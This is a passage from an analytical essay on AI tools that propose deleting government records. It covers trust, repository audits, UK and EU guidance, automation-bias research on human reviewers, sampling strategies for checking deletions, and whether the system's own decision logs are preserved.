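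Ryan was writing about systems built for narrow tasks, and a language model of 2026 can do far more. It can even generate text saying that it cares about the historical record. But his argument doesn't depend on how much a system can do, so greater ability alone doesn't answer it. A system with feelings or responsibilities of its own would weaken it. Karen Jones, one of the philosophers he draws on, allowed for this possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as saying that people can rely on machinery but trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

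Other philosophers think that people trust objects all the time. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that involves no belief about anyone's good will. A climber trusts a rope when she stops wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but he tests each step and so doesn't trust it. Nguyen says that people feel something sharper than disappointment when a trusted object fails, much as they do when their own memory fails, because they had made the object part of how they think and act. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also holds that people can trust objects and artifacts.

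Ryan and Nguyen disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Nguyen offers his account as an addition to the older ones and doesn't claim that a rope can be morally at fault. Ryan asks who can owe anything to the people who depend on a system, and an archive should accept his answer, because it leaves the blame with people who can be questioned. Nguyen describes what it is like to stop checking. He thinks nobody could get through a day without trusting some things this way, but warns that such trust is efficient because it removes checks. He also points out that complex technology can change without its users knowing. A records manager who opened fifty of a tool's proposed deletions every day in its first week, and none by its third month, has come to trust it in Nguyen's sense, perhaps without deciding to. She won't notice if the supplier then replaces the model.

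### What a repository audit checks

Archivists already have a formal test of trustworthiness in ISO 16363, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for auditing "trustworthy digital repositories". The standard originated with a committee of space agencies, which have to keep old mission data readable. According to RIMPA's *New Edition of ISO 16363 Released* (2025), a second edition replaced the 2012 text on 11 March 2025.

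Audits under ISO's *Audit and certification of trustworthy digital repositories* (2012) start with the organisation's governance, staffing, policies and finances, because an archive that runs out of money will lose its files however good its software is. They then cover how staff handle digital objects, as well as technical and security risks. An auditor might ask how the repository would discover that a file had become corrupted, or who would take over the collection if the institution closed. A separate standard, ISO (2014), sets requirements for the auditors and explains that "trustworthy" means able to keep digital information understandable and usable over the long term.

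That definition doesn't cover whether the repository keeps the right information. CCSDS's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2011), the space agencies' text behind the first edition, requires a mission statement committing the repository to preservation. But the repository writes its own mission, so an archive that kept only trivial records, such as canteen menus, could pass if it preserved them properly. The first edition did call for records of why repositories had turned away or discarded material submitted to them. These records are useful, but they don't cover what a department deletes before submission. If a tool deletes the flood barrier email from a shared drive, the national archive never receives it, and its auditors have no record of the deletion to check.

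To judge the system's competence at selection, auditors would need its recall on records that several archivists had labelled independently. To judge its reliability, they would need to measure recall again after every change to the model or collection. They could test the department's honesty by comparing its published estimate of losses with their own.

O'Neill warns that audits can distort what they measure. She gives the example of schools that teach badly because of how the government counts exam results. A limit on wrongful deletions could have a similar effect if a department, like the Cabinet Office, counted them as a share of all the files reviewed. A tool that wrongly deleted 15,000 of a million files would have an error rate of 1.5% and fail a 1% limit. If the department also ran the tool over 600,000 icons and scripts that nobody could want, the rate would fall to 0.94% and the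 tool would pass, even though it still wrongly deleted the same 15,000 files.

### What the British guidance asks for

*AI Insights*, as updated in November 2025, gives the 1% limit only as an example of a benchmark a department might set before development starts. Its matching example for needless retention is 5%, since keeping rubbish does less harm. Departments are supposed to choose levels that suit the consequences of an error, and stricter levels cost more to meet, according to the guidance.

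Staff then check a sample of the system's decisions before anyone acts on them. The guidance suggests a sample of either 10% of the items or 1,000 chosen at random. For a collection of a million files, the first means reading 100,000, 100 times as many as the second.

The guidance requires a "human-in-the-loop" whenever a model makes decisions that the organisation would normally expect to account for, including any that set or change retention rules. For old files, that person has to be a records professional, because the people who wrote the files have usually moved on. Her main job is to establish that the model works well enough to justify acting on it, and the guidance doesn't require her to look at each deletion. This is realistic, but people who hear that a human is in the loop may think someone opens the files.

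The guidance treats live email differently. There, the account's owner can also review the model's decisions. If she leaves it running, that might suggest either that it is mostly right or that she never looked in the folder where it put her messages.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. Many students with the computer also followed its instructions when the instruments showed that it was wrong.

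Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI system's errors, but less than one would hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the supplied rating was correct, the radiologists rated the scan correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. An archivist reviewing proposed deletions is in a comparable position, since she sees the system's recommendation before she forms her own judgment.

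Recent experiments with language models have found much the same. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% on diagnoses. Those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in half the cases scored 73%, so the training had not protected them. Shaw and Nave (January 2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. A correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying for right answers and giving feedback improved scores, but people still did worse with a faulty assistant.

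How well people review also depends on the design of the task. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A records office could easily create the same problem by letting reviewers approve a deletion with one click but making them fill in a form to refuse it. The software would then seem more accurate than it is. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a department that picks its reviewers from among the project's enthusiasts may miss more errors.

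Not every study finds automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a real failure at an American child welfare agency, where software had shown staff some miscalculated risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had talked to the callers and could see other records, which gave them information that the scores didn't reflect. This suggests that a reviewer needs to see the file itself, and preferably the files around it, to catch many of the system's mistakes. If she sees only a list of titles and the system's reasons, she has almost no basis for disagreeing.

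No comparable experiment on appraisal appears to exist, and archivists may face a difficulty mostly absent from these studies, which is that the errors they need to catch are rare. The radiologists saw a wrong rating in nearly a third of their test cases. In the earlier example of a million files, only about 0.3% of the proposed deletions were wrong, so a reviewer would agree with the system more than 300 times for every time she should object. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing files is a different task, but someone who has just read 300 worthless files is unlikely to give the next one her full attention.

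### Rules that require a person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require governments to keep people in charge of automated decisions. He found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. He argued that the policies may make matters worse, because a government can adopt a flawed system and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person also takes blame that belongs to whoever bought the system.

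Under the Cabinet Office's procedure, one officer approves each list of deletions by email. An officer who spent a full working week reviewing the 1.66 million files deleted in July 2022 would have had less than a tenth of a second for each. The officer can still do something useful, such as refusing a list that comes without test results. But the approval is evidence that the department followed its procedure, not that the deletions were sound.

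Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept the plan. Weak review is better than none only if it doesn't persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise have refused. An archive could test its reviewers cheaply by hiding 50 files that archivists have already judged valuable among the proposed deletions, then counting how many the reviewer decides to keep. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays.

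The test would also correct a bias in the department's own figures. Suppose 1.3% of the files in a sample are wrongful deletions, but the reviewer misses 30% of those deletions. She will report about 0.9%, and the system will pass a 1% limit that it actually exceeds.

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Its rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require designs that let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of this tendency, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

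These duties almost certainly don't apply to archival selection. The act lists the intended uses it considers high-risk, including certain systems for policing, hiring, benefits, border control and the courts, but sorting records for preservation or destruction isn't among them. A system that helps officials decide whether to grant someone a residence permit is on the list, while one that selects old landing cards for destruction isn't, even if those cards turn out to be the only proof of when that person arrived. An archive could still adopt the act's requirements voluntarily, and they would be a better starting point than a promise of human review with no details.

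### A million proposed deletions

Suppose a system proposes to delete a million files, 3,000 of them wrongly. At 30 seconds each, inspecting them all would take about 8,300 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person and would cost around £190,000 on the Cabinet Office's figures. If the reviewer missed 30% of the errors, she would rescue 2,100 files, with about four hours of review for each one, and the other 900 would be deleted with her approval. The table compares this with some other ways a department could use its reviewers' time.

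| What the reviewer reads | Files | Hours | Wrongful deletions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 3,000 |
| A random 10% | 100,000 | 833 | 300 |
| A random 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 3 |
| The 5% the system is least sure about | 50,000 | 417 | 2,400, if its scores are good |
| Ten files from each of 400 groups | 4,000 | 33 | 12, if errors are spread evenly |

Checking a random sample saves hardly any material from mistaken deletion, but it lets the department estimate the error rate, with the uncertainty described earlier, and decide whether to go ahead with the deletion at all. This works only if the department has said in advance what result would stop the deletion. Reading a random 10% is a poor compromise, because it takes one person about five months and still leaves 90% of the errors unseen.

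Reading the files the system is least sure about is a much better way to rescue records. The table assumes that 80% of the errors fall among the 5% of files with the highest value scores. At the same 30% miss rate, the reviewer would rescue 1,680 files, with about 15 minutes of work per rescue. Nearly one file in 20 would be a mistake, so she would have more reason to stay alert. But she would never see the 600 errors the system made confidently. If the system can't read scanned letters and scores them all near zero, this method will miss all of them. Only a random sample of the confident deletions could catch them, and a small sample may contain no scanned letters.

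A reviewer can catch errors that share a cause by examining the criteria for deletion. She could sort the million files into 400 groups of about 2,500 by the reason given for deletion, then read each reason and ten of the files. Suppose one group consists of WordPerfect documents that the system treats as obsolete, and 1,000 of the 2,500 are valuable. The chance that none of her ten is valuable is 0.6% (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). Changing one rule would then save all 1,000, far more than she could save by spending the same few minutes reading files one at a time. She could do this with a word list like the Lexicon because she can read its terms. With a trained classifier, she would have to group the files by format, date or office and hope that one grouping exposed the fault.

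Reviewing criteria doesn't reveal mistakes in applying them. A rule to keep all appeals may be sensible, but the system may still fail to recognise an appeal that a claimant wrote as an ordinary letter.

The three methods find different errors, and together they would take about 460 hours, or three months of one person's time. That is about a twentieth of the time needed to read everything, and it would probably do more good. A department should examine the criteria first, since every fault it finds there changes the list of deletions, and then read the uncertain files and draw the random sample. Inspecting every file still makes sense for a small series in which each loss is serious. A thousand appeals at 30 seconds each would take little more than a working day, though that is hardly enough time for each appeal. Te Papa's staff found that even short catalogue descriptions took considerable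 time to check.

### Will the system's own decisions be preserved?

All of this evidence consists of records, and somebody has to decide how long to keep them. Auditors next year will need the test results, and a historian in 2090 will want to know what the system was told to look for. *AI Insights* says it is "helpful" to log the date of each deletion, the titles of the items and the reason. It suggests that a department might also keep a summary of each folder it destroys, but doesn't say for how long. It also tells departments to dispose securely of their sample data once they no longer need it for development, testing or recordkeeping, and a hurried team might overlook the need for recordkeeping.

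American agencies have more detailed instructions. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham dates to 21 August 2026, says that whether AI material is a record depends on what an agency does with it. A prompt or an answer is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. Results that nobody acts on probably aren't records, and agencies may destroy non-records without permission. A log of everything staff do with an AI system doesn't become a record just because the agency keeps it, but if the security department later copies part of the log for an investigation, that part becomes a record.

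This rule is reasonable for an employee who asks a chatbot a few idle questions while planning a paper. But the guidance doesn't list deletion among the common uses of AI, and the rule doesn't clearly cover everything a deletion system produces. A list of files that an official approved for destruction would surely be a record, since the agency relied on it to make a decision. It's less clear whether the system's scores for the files it left alone would be records, because the agency arguably never acted on them. Yet auditors would need those scores to see how close the system came to deleting something important.

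Even material that counts as a record may not last. An agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another, as soon as the later record exists. It could plausibly treat the scores and draft reasons as intermediary once it had a final list. General schedules let agencies destroy their tests and evaluations of AI systems after a set period. They don't yet cover training data, so an agency needs its own approved schedule before it can destroy that. A commercial model such as Gemini or ChatGPT isn't a record unless the agency has substantially modified it, so no archive is likely to hold a copy that a historian could run.

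The guidance leaves each agency to decide which of its AI materials are records, with advice from the National Archives if it asks. For deletion systems, this means the office with the most to lose from the evidence decides whether it counts as a record. The National Archives could fix this by approving a system only if the agency keeps the model's name and version, every score, the labelled test files, and a note of what each reviewer saw and decided, along with the instructions and reasons. At a kilobyte per file, the scores and reasons for a million deletions would fill about one gigabyte. File titles can contain people's names, so the archive would have to keep part of this log closed to the public for as long as it would have closed the files.

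Someone would also have to protect the log from the system. The log would consist mostly of code and long lists of the titles of worthless files, and the Cabinet Office's tool, for one, treats database scripts as containing almost nothing of value. If a department ran such a tool over its old drives in 2036, the tool might propose deleting the records of the 2026 deletions among the first files.
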